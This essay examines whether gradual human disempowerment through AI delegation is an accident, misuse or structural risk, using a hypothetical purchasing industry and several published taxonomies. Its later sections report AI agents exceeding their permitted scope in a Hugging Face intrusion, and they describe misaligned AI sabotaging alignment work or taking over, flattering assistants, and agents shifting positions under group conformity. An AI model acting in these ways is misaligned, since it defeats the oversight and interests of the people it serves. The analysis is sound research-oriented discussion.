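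### Misuse without malice

If misuse requires malice, the purchasing firms are not guilty of it, because they want to save money and wish nobody harm. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wider definition, unethical use, might include a firm that went ahead knowing its savings would reduce other people's influence.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought that neither word suited this kind of conduct. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, discussed existential risks ("x-risks"), which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Krueger argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who gets exactly what they wanted. Krueger expected most of the danger to come from people who deploy AI recklessly, with no malice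 but little regard for the harm to others, because most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

Several AI safety researchers objected in the comments. John Wentworth said that "accident" already suggested an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in most industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implied that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that people would conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that made them careless.

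Steven Byrnes similarly pointed out that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had the word "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He wanted to keep a word for cases where an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however negligent they had been. Krueger replied, "A known side-effect is not an accident," and also objected that even a broad definition like Byrnes's assumes one program that somebody decides to run. That objection applies to gradual disempowerment, which involves many programs and no single decision to run them.

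Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for these risks, and gave an example that fits neither. Two countries go to war, and the generals on each side want their AI to win even if bystanders die. Together, the two AIs kill everyone. Each AI does what its side wanted, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. Byrnes thought researchers could usually set such cases aside as exceptions. Gradual disempowerment is similar, with competing firms in place of armies, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it is too important to set aside.

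Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" implies. Krueger's critics use it for harm that nobody was trying to cause and treat blame as a separate matter, while Krueger thinks most people take it to mean that nobody is to blame. The critics' usage seems clearer for classifying risks, because investigators can often find out what a system's designers wanted before anyone agrees on who was at fault. But it leaves open whether knowingly harming others is misuse.

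Stretching "misuse" so far also raises a practical problem. Kroll and colleagues recall that factory owners and machine designers once blamed injuries on workers' misuse of the machines. They think AI developers do something similar when they leave difficult decisions to users and then blame the users for the results. If regulators called gradual disempowerment misuse, they might pursue purchasing managers, who can't easily act differently while their competitors are delegating to AI.

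### The legal ladder of fault

Criminal law offers finer distinctions than either word. Krueger's post included a slide adapted from the work of the researcher Hal Ashton. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, arranges the levels of fault in English and American law by how blameworthy they are. The terms vary between countries, but the order is roughly this:

| Level | Test | Example |
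|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The person aimed at the result | An assassin fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely, and hits |
| Oblique intent | The person did not aim at the result but knew it was virtually certain | Someone blows up an airliner for the insurance money, knowing the passengers will die |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly took a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A hunter shoots at something in the bushes, unsure whether it is a person |
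| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk but did not | A hunter shoots without considering that anyone might be there |
| Accident | None of the above | A well-kept rifle goes off because of a hidden defect |

The first three examples come from Ashton, who also includes strict liability, under which a person can be liable for a harm regardless of what they intended or knew.

Oblique intent matters most for the wide reading of misuse. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that a narrow idea of intent lets people describe unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. Wanting only the money is no defence for the bomber. In England and Wales, a jury may find intent if the defendant's actions were virtually certain to cause death or serious injury and the defendant knew it. The *Model Penal Code*, a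 template that many US states have adapted, has a similar category for people who act "knowingly", which requires them to be aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the result.

So the law sometimes treats a known side effect almost as severely as an intended effect. If "unethical use" followed the same principle, a firm could misuse AI without wishing anyone harm. Whether the purchasing firms are misusing AI depends on which result they are held responsible for.

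### Where a purchasing firm stands

When a firm delegates its purchasing, it directly intends to take 1,000 decisions a year away from people, because that is how it saves money. Ashton explains that the law treats a necessary means to an end as intended. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. But a firm does nothing wrong simply by changing who makes its own purchasing decisions.

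The firm also costs each of its rivals $2,000 a year by pushing prices down. A manager who understands the market would know this was practically certain, which makes it an oblique intention. Yet this is ordinary competition. Ashton cites the legal scholar Peter Cane's view that the law requires a higher level of intent than recklessness for some economic harms, including those from competition, because it would otherwise stop acceptable business. In such cases courts have to look at the firm's purpose, and a firm that delegates to save money has a different purpose from one that sets out to ruin a competitor.

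The harm that matters for gradual disempowerment is the shared one, that people lose their hold over the industry's suppliers. Oblique intent fits the early firms badly because they don't know enough about where the industry is heading. The first firm to delegate couldn't be certain that 94 others would follow. Later firms know more, but oblique intent fits them badly too, because each still contributes only one percentage point. The ninety-fifth could be almost certain of the outcome, but if it had held back, people would have kept only 6% of the decisions instead of 5%.

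Recklessness looks more promising because it requires awareness of a risk rather than certainty. Under the *Model Penal Code*, however, the risk must be unjustifiable, and a firm could point to the $19 million a year that customers eventually save. Ignoring the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. When the fiftieth firm delegates, half the industry will be doing the same. Barkett and colleagues observe that when a technology has no mature safety standard, common practice becomes the standard. If courts reasoned the same way, it would become harder to call each firm reckless as delegation spread and the shared loss grew.

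Negligence requires less, because the firm need only have failed to notice a risk that it should have noticed. Published warnings about gradual disempowerment make ignorance harder to plead, but the firm's other defences remain. Purchasing managers also might not see themselves as reckless. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, predicted this reaction among researchers. He expected those who heard about "recklessness risk" to find nothing reckless in their own thoughts and conclude that they were not to blame.

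A typical firm therefore has a low degree of culpability for the shared loss. If it delegated to AI before anyone could reasonably have foreseen that loss, its part was an accident in the legal sense. If it delegated later, it may have been negligent, although it would have a reasonable defence. In either case, its conduct could hardly be called misuse.

Unlike any one of the 95 firms, a company that sold purchasing software to all of them could see the total from its own sales records, and its product would account for the whole fall from 100% to 5%. Its customers' choices would still come between its sales and the loss, so even this company might not meet the legal test for oblique intent. But suppose it also lobbied successfully against a law that would have let all 95 firms return to human buyers together, and did so to keep its customers dependent. It would then directly intend that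 dependence, and the wide definition of misuse would fit its conduct much better than that of the firms it supplied.

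## Whether the loss is a structural risk

The labels "accident" and "misuse" don't fit the 95 firms that handed their purchasing to AI, because their software worked and they only wanted to save money. That leaves "structural" for what they did together, but researchers use the word in three ways. Some treat it as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. Others use it for a class of risks that arise mainly from incentives. Google DeepMind uses it for harms that nobody could have prevented by changing a single person or AI system. Gradual disempowerment fits all three meanings, but some are more informative than others.

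### A way of looking at any risk

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* because they had noticed people using "structural risk" for different ideas. They see structure as "first and foremost" a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. On this view, it doesn't make sense to ask what share of AI's existential risk is structural, because any risk can be studied from that perspective. People can instead ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

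In the purchasing industry, changing incentives would work much better than the alternatives. A tax of $200,000 a year on every firm that delegates would turn each firm's $198,000 gain into a $2,000 loss, so every firm would do better with human buyers. People would keep all 100,000 decisions, though customers would miss out on lower prices. Persuading one firm to keep its human buyers would preserve 1% of the decisions. Deterring malicious users would not help because there are none, and since the software already works, better engineering would only give firms more reason to delegate.

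The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment itself as a perspective of this kind. It praises Kulveit and colleagues for "a nice lens on the role that structural and competitive dynamics play" in threats from misaligned AI and from concentrated power. On that reading, gradual disempowerment helps explain two other dangers and may not need its own category.

### Risks that arise mainly from incentives

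Clarke and Whittlestone still find it useful to speak of types of risk that come mostly from structural factors. They describe AI risks with structural causes and "non-AI" risks to which AI contributes, such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has exposed one side's missiles. These two groups match the two directions of influence in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article.

Most of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples of AI risks with structural causes are also accidents or misuse. For instance, researchers might publish a language model to improve their reputations, and other people might then use it to spread misinformation. The exceptions are some stories in which AI improves gradually and competition leads people to hand over more and more control to it, including part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The people in these stories are competent and mean no harm, but they can't keep up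 economically or militarily without handing over control. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that such risks are "disjoint from misuse and accident risks". They wrote this before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so that paper's central mechanism was already classed as a structural risk before it got its present name.

Their conclusion has a gap, however. At the top of the post, they define accidents as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, but they call the handover stories separate from accidents because nobody in them is incompetent. They also describe the same stories as failures of AI alignment. If the AI systems do things nobody intended, the stories are accidents by that definition, however competent the people are. The purchasing example avoids this problem because its software does what the owners want.

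Clarke and Whittlestone also warn that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. In a later comment on the post, Clarke considered calling a harm an accident if it came mostly from incompetence, misuse if mostly from bad intent, and structural if mostly from incentives. Clarke thought this "kind of unnecessary/confusing", since it is unclear what "mostly" means. The vagueness matters little for 100 invented firms with no malice, no incompetence and a strong incentive, but it would matter more in a real economy, where people would also be using AI carelessly and maliciously.

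Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, gives a longer account. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider society, including incentives, imbalances of power and events that feed back on one another. Kilian sorts them into three kinds:

- **Structural causes:** social conditions that lead to a hazard, such as competition that pushes a company to release an untested model.
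- **AI system causes:** capabilities that lead to a hazard, such as a system that makes it easier to design a biological weapon.
- **Feedback loops:** cycles that make matters worse, such as an arms race in which each country's investment alarms the others.

Kilian admits that deciding which came first is a chicken-and-egg problem.

Kilian lists the transfer of human decisions to AI among the structural causes and calls it "especially concerning". Businesses and governments adopt AI to save effort, and each time they give up a little control. Kilian also thinks AI could narrow the choices people consider. An AI system recommends what looks best based on past evidence, people follow the recommendation, and their choices become evidence for the next recommendation. Intelligence agencies, for example, collect far more data than their analysts can read, so they have good reason to let AI pick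 out what matters. In time it may be hard to tell whether the government or the AI is setting the agencies' priorities.

If this happened, counting decisions would understate the loss. A human buyer at one of the five firms that never delegated might choose every supplier from a shortlist that AI had drawn up. People would still officially make 5% of the industry's decisions, but they would have less influence over the industry than that figure suggests. Kilian argues from a plausible mechanism but does not measure how strong it is.

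### Harms that no single agent could have prevented

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues), its plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It divides the dangers into four areas, chosen so that risks in the same area would call for similar countermeasures.

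| Area | What happens | Main driver | The purchasing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hostile user | Does not fit: the owners want lower costs |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A hostile AI system | Does not fit: the software does what its developer wanted |
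| Mistakes | A short series of outputs causes harm that the AI system did not foresee | A complicated world | Does not fit: each order is sound, and the loss builds up over many orders |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented the harm | Incentives, culture and similar conditions | Fits |

The four areas can overlap, and Shah and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. The case of the software company that lobbied against a law letting all 95 firms return to human buyers could fall outside all four. "Misuse" here means a user acting against the developer's wishes, but in this case the developer is responsible. If the company's lobbying stopped the law, the harm is not structural either, because that one company could have prevented it by not lobbying.

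Applying the single-agent counterfactual to the firms shows that no one firm could have prevented much of the loss by refusing to delegate. After 95 firms have delegated, people make 5% of the decisions. If one of those firms had refused, people would make 6%, and its manager would have given up $198,000 a year to reduce the loss from 95 percentage points to 94.

Even that one point might not last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained that when one group gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt the same methods or lose their resources to it. The firms in the example all stay the same size, but the one that refused to use AI would earn $312,000 a year while each of the others earned $512,000. If the firm that refused had less to invest and began to shrink, the share of decisions made by people would shrink too.

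Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault", which is a different condition. If all 95 managers knew where their industry was heading, each might deserve some blame, even though none could have prevented the outcome alone. Rohin Shah, the lead author, had complained in 2023 that "structural" sounded like an excuse. The counterfactual avoids that problem because it leaves the question of blame open.

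Their fuller discussion adds the conditions that no person or AI system intends the harm and that its cause extends over so long a period that people should in principle have plenty of time to act. One of their examples, citing Kulveit and colleagues, is AI taking over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control. But they also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research until people have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and respond. People could then lose influence through many small steps without having many years to react.

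### Who counts as a single agent

Under the counterfactual test, the same loss can count as structural in one case and not in another. Suppose one company owned all 100 firms. It would save $20 million a year by delegating all 100,000 decisions, and without competitors it could keep the whole saving. People would lose more decisions than they do under competition. But the owner alone could have prevented the loss, so it would no longer be structural by Shah and colleagues' definition.

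A similar problem arises if all 95 firms use copies of the same AI model. Changing one firm's copy would affect only that firm's orders. The developer could restore all 95 percentage points at once by changing the model so that a person had to approve every order. Each firm would then have a $198,000 incentive to switch to another supplier, so the change would last only if no other supplier offered similar software.

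The counterfactual test also depends on how concentrated control of a government is, which is a poor guide to how much influence people have lost. A dictator acting alone could forbid AI purchasing, whereas a law in a democracy usually needs the agreement of many people. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes the same loss structural in the democracy but not in the dictatorship.

### Why a developer might leave structural risks aside

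Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Developers can work on both directly by restricting access to dangerous capabilities, training models more carefully and monitoring them. Structural risks are "a much bigger category", and each often needs its own approach. Many need new norms or institutions, which an AI company cannot create by itself. People may first need a political debate about what would count as a solution.

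They expect some of their technical work to help anyway. If developers learn to train models to follow imprecise instructions reliably, governments will be able to regulate models through such instructions. For instance, a regulator could require all purchasing software to avoid suppliers that pollute rivers. People would then regain some influence over suppliers without returning to human buyers. But someone outside the company would have to set and enforce the rule.

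This is a reasonable division of work for a technical research plan, and Shah and colleagues describe the problems they set aside as serious. But a developer can cite the classification as a reason to leave gradual disempowerment to others.

### The case for the label

Gradual disempowerment is a better example of structural risk than some of the cases Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea to cover. In their nuclear example, a leader still has to order the attack and could refuse. One government could deliberately destroy privacy. In the purchasing industry, no order or plan brings about the loss, and a single refusal changes almost nothing.

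The scenario also resembles the long-term effects of the combustion engine, which Dafoe used in a 2020 essay to explain structural risk. Engines contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, but it is hard to fault any one person or group for negligence or bad intent. Dafoe described the effects of technology as often diffuse, uncertain, delayed and hard to cover in contracts. Lost influence over suppliers fits that description. A firm that delegates takes one percentage point from the public as a whole, people may not miss it for years, and no particular person could negotiate compensation.

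The label is also useful in practice, because a government that accepted it would look for measures that affect every firm, such as the $200,000 tax.

### If every risk is structural

Calling gradual disempowerment structural is not very informative if every other risk is structural too. Clarke and Whittlestone raise this difficulty themselves, and Kilian agrees that structural risks are hard to separate from others and "can be framed more clearly as a perspective". Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", in which case the label excludes few risks.

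Other terms have a similar problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harms that AI causes through its own actions, harms that it enables a malicious user to cause, and "sociotechnical" harms that arise when people, institutions and technology interact. It acknowledges that these categories overlap, because people always deploy AI in some social setting.

The objection is right about the perspective, which was never meant to sort risks. It also weakens the category based on incentives, since nearly every risk involves incentives. The single-agent counterfactual holds up better as a matter of degree, measured by how much of a harm one agent could have prevented by acting differently. An attentive operator would probably have prevented most or all of the harm in the fatal Uber crash, while one agent in the purchasing industry could have prevented about 1%. Both cases have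 structural causes, but gradual disempowerment is far more structural on this measure.

### One label for unlike problems

Shah and colleagues wanted the risks in each of their areas to have similar countermeasures, but they say that structural risks often each need their own approach. They give this as a reason for leaving structural risks out of their plan. It is also a reason to doubt that structural risks form a useful group, although the paper does not draw that conclusion.

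Their own examples show how mixed the group is. Besides gradual loss of control, they include chatbots that distract people from real relationships, dictatorships that AI surveillance makes harder to overthrow, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious and deserve moral consideration. These problems call for different remedies. A law on the moral status of AI, for example, would not make a dictatorship easier to overthrow.

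Remedies for two structural risks can even conflict. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes organisations that ask language models for advice on hard strategic questions without good evidence that the models can answer them. People cannot easily spot bad advice on such questions, so they come to trust the models too much and check them less. Other organisations copy the practice, and it becomes normal. Pilditch calls this a misuse risk that structural feedback loops make worse, and recommends giving people an accurate picture of how well AI performs. In the purchasing industry, that remedy would give the remaining firms even more reason to delegate, because the software finds better prices than people do.

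Experts also attribute very different dangers to structure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered a survey in several rounds and could revise their views. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, they put the probability of catastrophic harm above 10% for five kinds of risk: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, centralised power, and environmental harm. They attributed much of the remaining danger to structural dynamics, such as economies of scale in computing and feedback between commercial and political power. The study concludes that safeguards built into AI models cannot resolve these dynamics. But a government is unlikely to use the same policy against cyberattacks and unemployment.

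"Accident" is a broad heading too, since it covers both a robot that breaks a vase and a reactor that melts down. A broad heading is still useful for ruling out some remedies. If a risk is structural, repairing one model or punishing one firm will not be enough, but people have to study the particular risk to find out what would be.

### Coordination through weakened institutions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main remedy for structural risks was shared norms and institutions, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Unlike ozone depletion, gradual disempowerment might make governments less able to negotiate such agreements, because the state is one of the societal systems over which people could lose influence.

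Much of this objection has already been published. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies could use their gains from AI to lobby for looser rules. Participants in the Delphi study named AI developers and governance bodies as the two groups most responsible for dealing with the risks, and the study warns that these groups may weaken together instead of making up for each other's failures. Kilian points out that regulators often have limited technical expertise, divided responsibilities and slow procedures, while journalists may lack access to the systems they want to investigate. Dafoe suggests that over the past two centuries new technology has favoured workers and liberal institutions partly because economies and armies needed them, and that this may not continue. Doubting the structural category itself because of these warnings is a further inference.

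The purchasing example suggests that support for a ban depends heavily on its timing. Suppose a legislature considers banning AI purchasing after ten firms have delegated. A ban would return the other 90 firms to their original earnings, a gain of $20,000 each, while the ten that delegated would lose $180,000 each. After 95 firms have delegated, the remaining five would gain $190,000 each from a ban and the 95 would lose $10,000 each. The ban would also cost customers $2 million a year at the earlier stage and $19 million at the later one. Most firms would therefore support a ban while people still made 90% of the decisions, but the public would have little to complain about then. By the time the loss was obvious, most firms and all their customers would have a reason to oppose a ban.

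Institutions might still act in time. Dafoe notes that people who expect to lose from a new technology often organise before it arrives, with results ranging from minor legal protections to revolutions. Jedlička adds that the European Union has long experience of regulating markets and protecting workers, and that the Chinese Communist Party has enough control over the economy to slow or redirect the use of AI. Either could limit delegation at home, but would then face competition from countries that had not limited it.

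A risk can be structural even if its remedy is unreliable, so gradual disempowerment can still be described as structural despite this objection. The objection is a bigger problem for Shah and colleagues' grouping, which they based on countermeasures. If the usual countermeasure for structural risks works only early on, policymakers need to know how far the loss has progressed as well as its category.

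### Decisions that no person makes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about pressure on well-meaning decision-makers, as did Clarke and Whittlestone. Their examples all involve people, such as the engineers at Uber. But once 95 firms have delegated decisions to AI, no person makes most of the decisions that an analyst would want to explain. The structural scheme may therefore assume human decision-makers whom gradual disempowerment removes. This objection does not seem to have appeared in print in this form.

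Jedlička would dispute its premise, because he thinks people will resist being removed. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these revolts often had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat people as "relatively static onlookers". If he is right, people will keep responding to incentives as voters, strikers and saboteurs even after they stop making an industry's daily decisions.

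The scheme can also cover AI systems that make decisions. Shah and colleagues include such systems among the parties whose interactions cause structural harm, and Critch's concept of a robust agent-agnostic process is meant to apply regardless of who or what carries out each step. Purchasing software that compares costs would respond to a $200,000 tax much as a manager would.

Other pressures work only on people. A manager may keep human buyers out of loyalty, or obey a law for fear of prison or disgrace. The norms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe hoped to build depend partly on such feelings, which software may lack. So a structural account explains well why people hand over their decisions, but what happens afterwards depends more on the AI systems' goals and on who instructs them.

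## Whether the scenario stays free of bad actors and failing AI

The industry of 100 firms is an invented example with no villains or faulty software. In a real economy, some companies would lobby to keep people dependent on AI, some rulers would take advantage of citizens they no longer needed, and some AI systems would misbehave. If gradual disempowerment always required one of these, it might belong under misuse or accident.

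### One outcome, several causes

Disempowerment is an outcome, whereas accident, misuse and structure describe how a harm comes about. People could permanently lose their influence in at least three ways:

| Route | How people lose influence | Does anyone intend it? | Nearest heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A small group uses AI to seize the state | Yes, the plotters | Misuse |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and take control | No person does | Accident |
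| Accumulated delegation | Firms, governments and individuals hand over tasks until people cannot take them back | No | Structural |

The scheme can therefore classify only particular routes to permanent disempowerment, not the outcome itself, much as a house fire counts as arson or an accident depending on how it started.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of how AI might lead to permanent catastrophe, separates outcomes from causes. The outcomes, which can overlap, are human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. The causes include misaligned AI, harmful use, organisational failure and competition. The analysis describes accumulated delegation as "one possible route" to disempowerment. An argument for this route has to show that AI takes over important decisions, that people lose meaningful influence as a result, and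 that they also lose every realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone does not establish the other two points, because people may still be able to change an AI system's objectives or replace it.

The analysis also explains why a study of catastrophes would not cover this route. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let *E* be any of the three permanent outcomes. Then:

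P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*)

The first term covers catastrophes that end in a permanent loss. Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second term, and anyone who leaves that term out assumes it is zero. The analysis does not estimate either term. Their causes can overlap even though the two probabilities do not. Growing dependence on AI could leave people with fewer ways to stop a catastrophe, and a catastrophe could speed up their disempowerment.

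Unlike the other two routes, a coup leaves some people with more power than ever, though for everyone else the outcome would be much the same. The analysis doesn't settle whether influence held by a dozen people counts as humanity's, and so whether humanity as a whole would have lost its influence.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which research that makes AI more obedient may reduce the danger of a takeover by AI while increasing the danger of a coup. An AI system that pursued human goals would have no reason to disempower humanity, but it would pursue the goals of whichever humans controlled it. If a few people had a near-monopoly on such systems, they could use them to take control of everyone else.

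### People who exploit the drift

Deliberate wrongdoing could also occur along the delegation route. Suppose again that a legislature considers banning AI purchasing after ten firms have delegated. The company that sells the software defeats the ban by lobbying, and another 85 firms delegate. The ban would also have sent the first ten firms back to human buyers, so without the lobbying people would have kept all of the industry's decisions instead of 5%. By that reckoning, the whole loss depends on the company's conduct, and that conduct looks like misuse in the wide sense.

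But competition was just as necessary. If delegating had not gained each firm $198,000 a year, all 95 would have kept their human buyers whether or not the ban passed. Someone else might also have lobbied if the software company had not. Going back to human buyers would have cost the first ten firms $180,000 a year each, or $1.8 million in total, so they had good reason to pay for their own campaign. In that case the software company resembles the skier in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche, who sets off a slide that the next skier would probably have started anyway.

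A ruler can also exploit gradual disempowerment. For example, the president of a state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies and relies on automated security forces might cancel an election. This is misuse by any definition, and the president is the culprit. But in an earlier decade the order might have failed, because soldiers could have refused to enforce it and workers could have gone on strike. Delegating their work to AI removed those checks, though it didn't create the president's wish to stay in office.

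Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how power would pass to owners of capital, business executives and officials once states no longer needed their citizens' work. These groups could let markets, competition and cultural change take their course. The result would resemble that of a coup, but nobody would need to plan it. According to the post, this is much more convincing than a story in which every human loses power, but coups are still the greater worry because they would concentrate power further.

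### Whether aligned AI would prevent the loss

The same post makes the best-developed case that a total loss of human influence implies faulty AI. It points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. If researchers had solved alignment, these people could have truthful AI advisers more capable than any human. The advisers would warn them before they lost control and help them negotiate a way out. Leaders generally want to keep their power, so they would act on the warning. If they lost power anyway, something must have been wrong with their AI, and the loss would be an accident.

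The post applies similar reasoning to the economy. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems could push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, and governments could tax whatever was left. Wealth might be extremely unequal, but humans would hold it, and those with money would still decide which cultural products succeeded.

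On this basis, the post's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The post is described as very rough notes from a couple of days' reading, so the figure is only an impression. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss at all, since well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than people.

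The blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view, that gradual disempowerment will happen by default even if developers succeed in aligning AI "to a given user and developer". People would voluntarily keep giving AI more power until it controlled the future and a growing share of the future's resources.

The purchasing industry shows how AI could serve every user even as people in the industry lost influence. Suppose a perfectly truthful adviser tells each manager that people will lose nearly all their influence over suppliers if the other firms delegate, and that the manager's own firm will earn $198,000 more a year by delegating, whatever the others do. Each manager then understands the danger but still has the same incentive to delegate.

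*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that AI could help people coordinate. Parties that deal with one another repeatedly can often keep an agreement because each knows that cheating will end it. But this threat works only if ending the agreement would hurt them. If all 100 firms delegate, each saves $200,000 but loses $200,000 from the fall in prices, so it still earns $500,000. A firm that broke an agreement to keep human buyers would make an extra $198,000 until the others followed, and would then be no worse off than if everyone had kept the agreement. The firms could coordinate perfectly and still have no reason to preserve human influence, because the loss falls on the public.

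The argument about truthful advisers is much stronger for heads of government and of AI companies, since they would be losing their own power. It supports the post's view that a few people would probably keep control, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

### Advice that people may not want

Truthful advisers help only if people want to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts the scenario but also tries to make the strongest case for it, which relies on this limitation. In this version, hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models of about 20 leading AI companies for particular customers. People come to favour assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Some still insist on truthful AI, but they are less enthusiastic about deploying AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of resources shrinks.

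In this version the AI is somewhat misaligned, though it does not seek power, so "accident" is a more plausible label than it was for the purchasing software. But the companies know what they are selling and many customers prefer it, so Krueger's remark that a known side effect is not an accident would apply here too.

According to the post, such mild misalignment probably would not last. People would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, at more than 100 times the speed of human thought. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress and their successors would be better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would become an ordinary AI takeover. The post describes one possible exception, in which researchers solve the technical problem but society chooses not to make AI truthful or devoted to human interests.

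Some evidence suggests that people do not always prefer the AI that protects their independence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Users approved of conversations the researchers had flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower the user at a higher rate than the baseline. The study also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones. Developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

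The study offers two explanations. Training on users' short-term approval may be a poor method, or people may have a lasting wish to defer. The first would be a defect for developers to fix, but in the second case an assistant that lets people defer is doing what they ask. The study covers only individual conversations, though, and a government's adviser might behave differently.

Taking good advice can also become a form of delegation. A president who followed all of an AI's recommendations for avoiding disempowerment might keep the office but make few of its decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that as a user stops second-guessing an AI system that can only talk, the system gains the power to act. Testers might establish before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user comes to trust the system.

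### What "aligned" has to mean

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "aligned". If it means doing what the user and developer want, the purchasing software is aligned and people lose their influence anyway. If it also requires protecting people's influence over the long run, then the loss implies misalignment by definition.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, explains the problem with working backwards from harm to misalignment. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and people can call almost any bad result unintended afterwards, so misalignment explains every failure and no evidence could count against it. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges conduct by what people could have known at the time, and proposes specifying the target before looking at the consequences.

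One of Großmann's examples is an AI system that in 2000 invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The system's developers would have had good reason to call it aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, that would not show that the system had been misaligned.

The purchasing software meets this standard. Its owner wanted good parts at lower prices, and it supplies them whether one firm uses it or 95 do. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 did not meet the standard. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents knowingly exceeded a limit, so they were misaligned regardless of how much damage they did.

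Großmann also argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective. For example, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that AI agents that were aligned when tested alone could adopt the opposite position when they faced a majority that held it. Stubborn agents could shift the whole group to a new position, which the group kept after the researchers removed those agents.

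This supports Großmann's point that testing systems one at a time is not enough. It is weaker support for the idea that disempowerment needs no AI failure, because the agents did behave badly once they were in a group. In a real deployment, such a case could involve misuse, accident and structure together. Planting stubborn agents to manipulate the others would be misuse. The other agents would behave in ways their developers had not intended, which would be an accident. Pressure to conform would be a structural cause, because it would keep the group from changing its position after the culprit had gone.

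### If people fight back

The drift described so far meets little opposition, and Jedlička thinks this is the main weakness of gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that they leave out conflict and anything else that might slow or reverse the loss. This is part of his broader criticism that they are too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

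Jedlička's alternative begins with how people interpret a technology. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could similarly change its course before it has the effects people fear. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect it. A published warning of gradual disempowerment could then help prevent it.

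Jedlička expects opposing blocs to form. The "AI-loyalists" would include AI entrepreneurs and the many workers whose livelihoods depended on their companies. People who had lost jobs or autonomy would oppose them. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 campaign for rules on AI.

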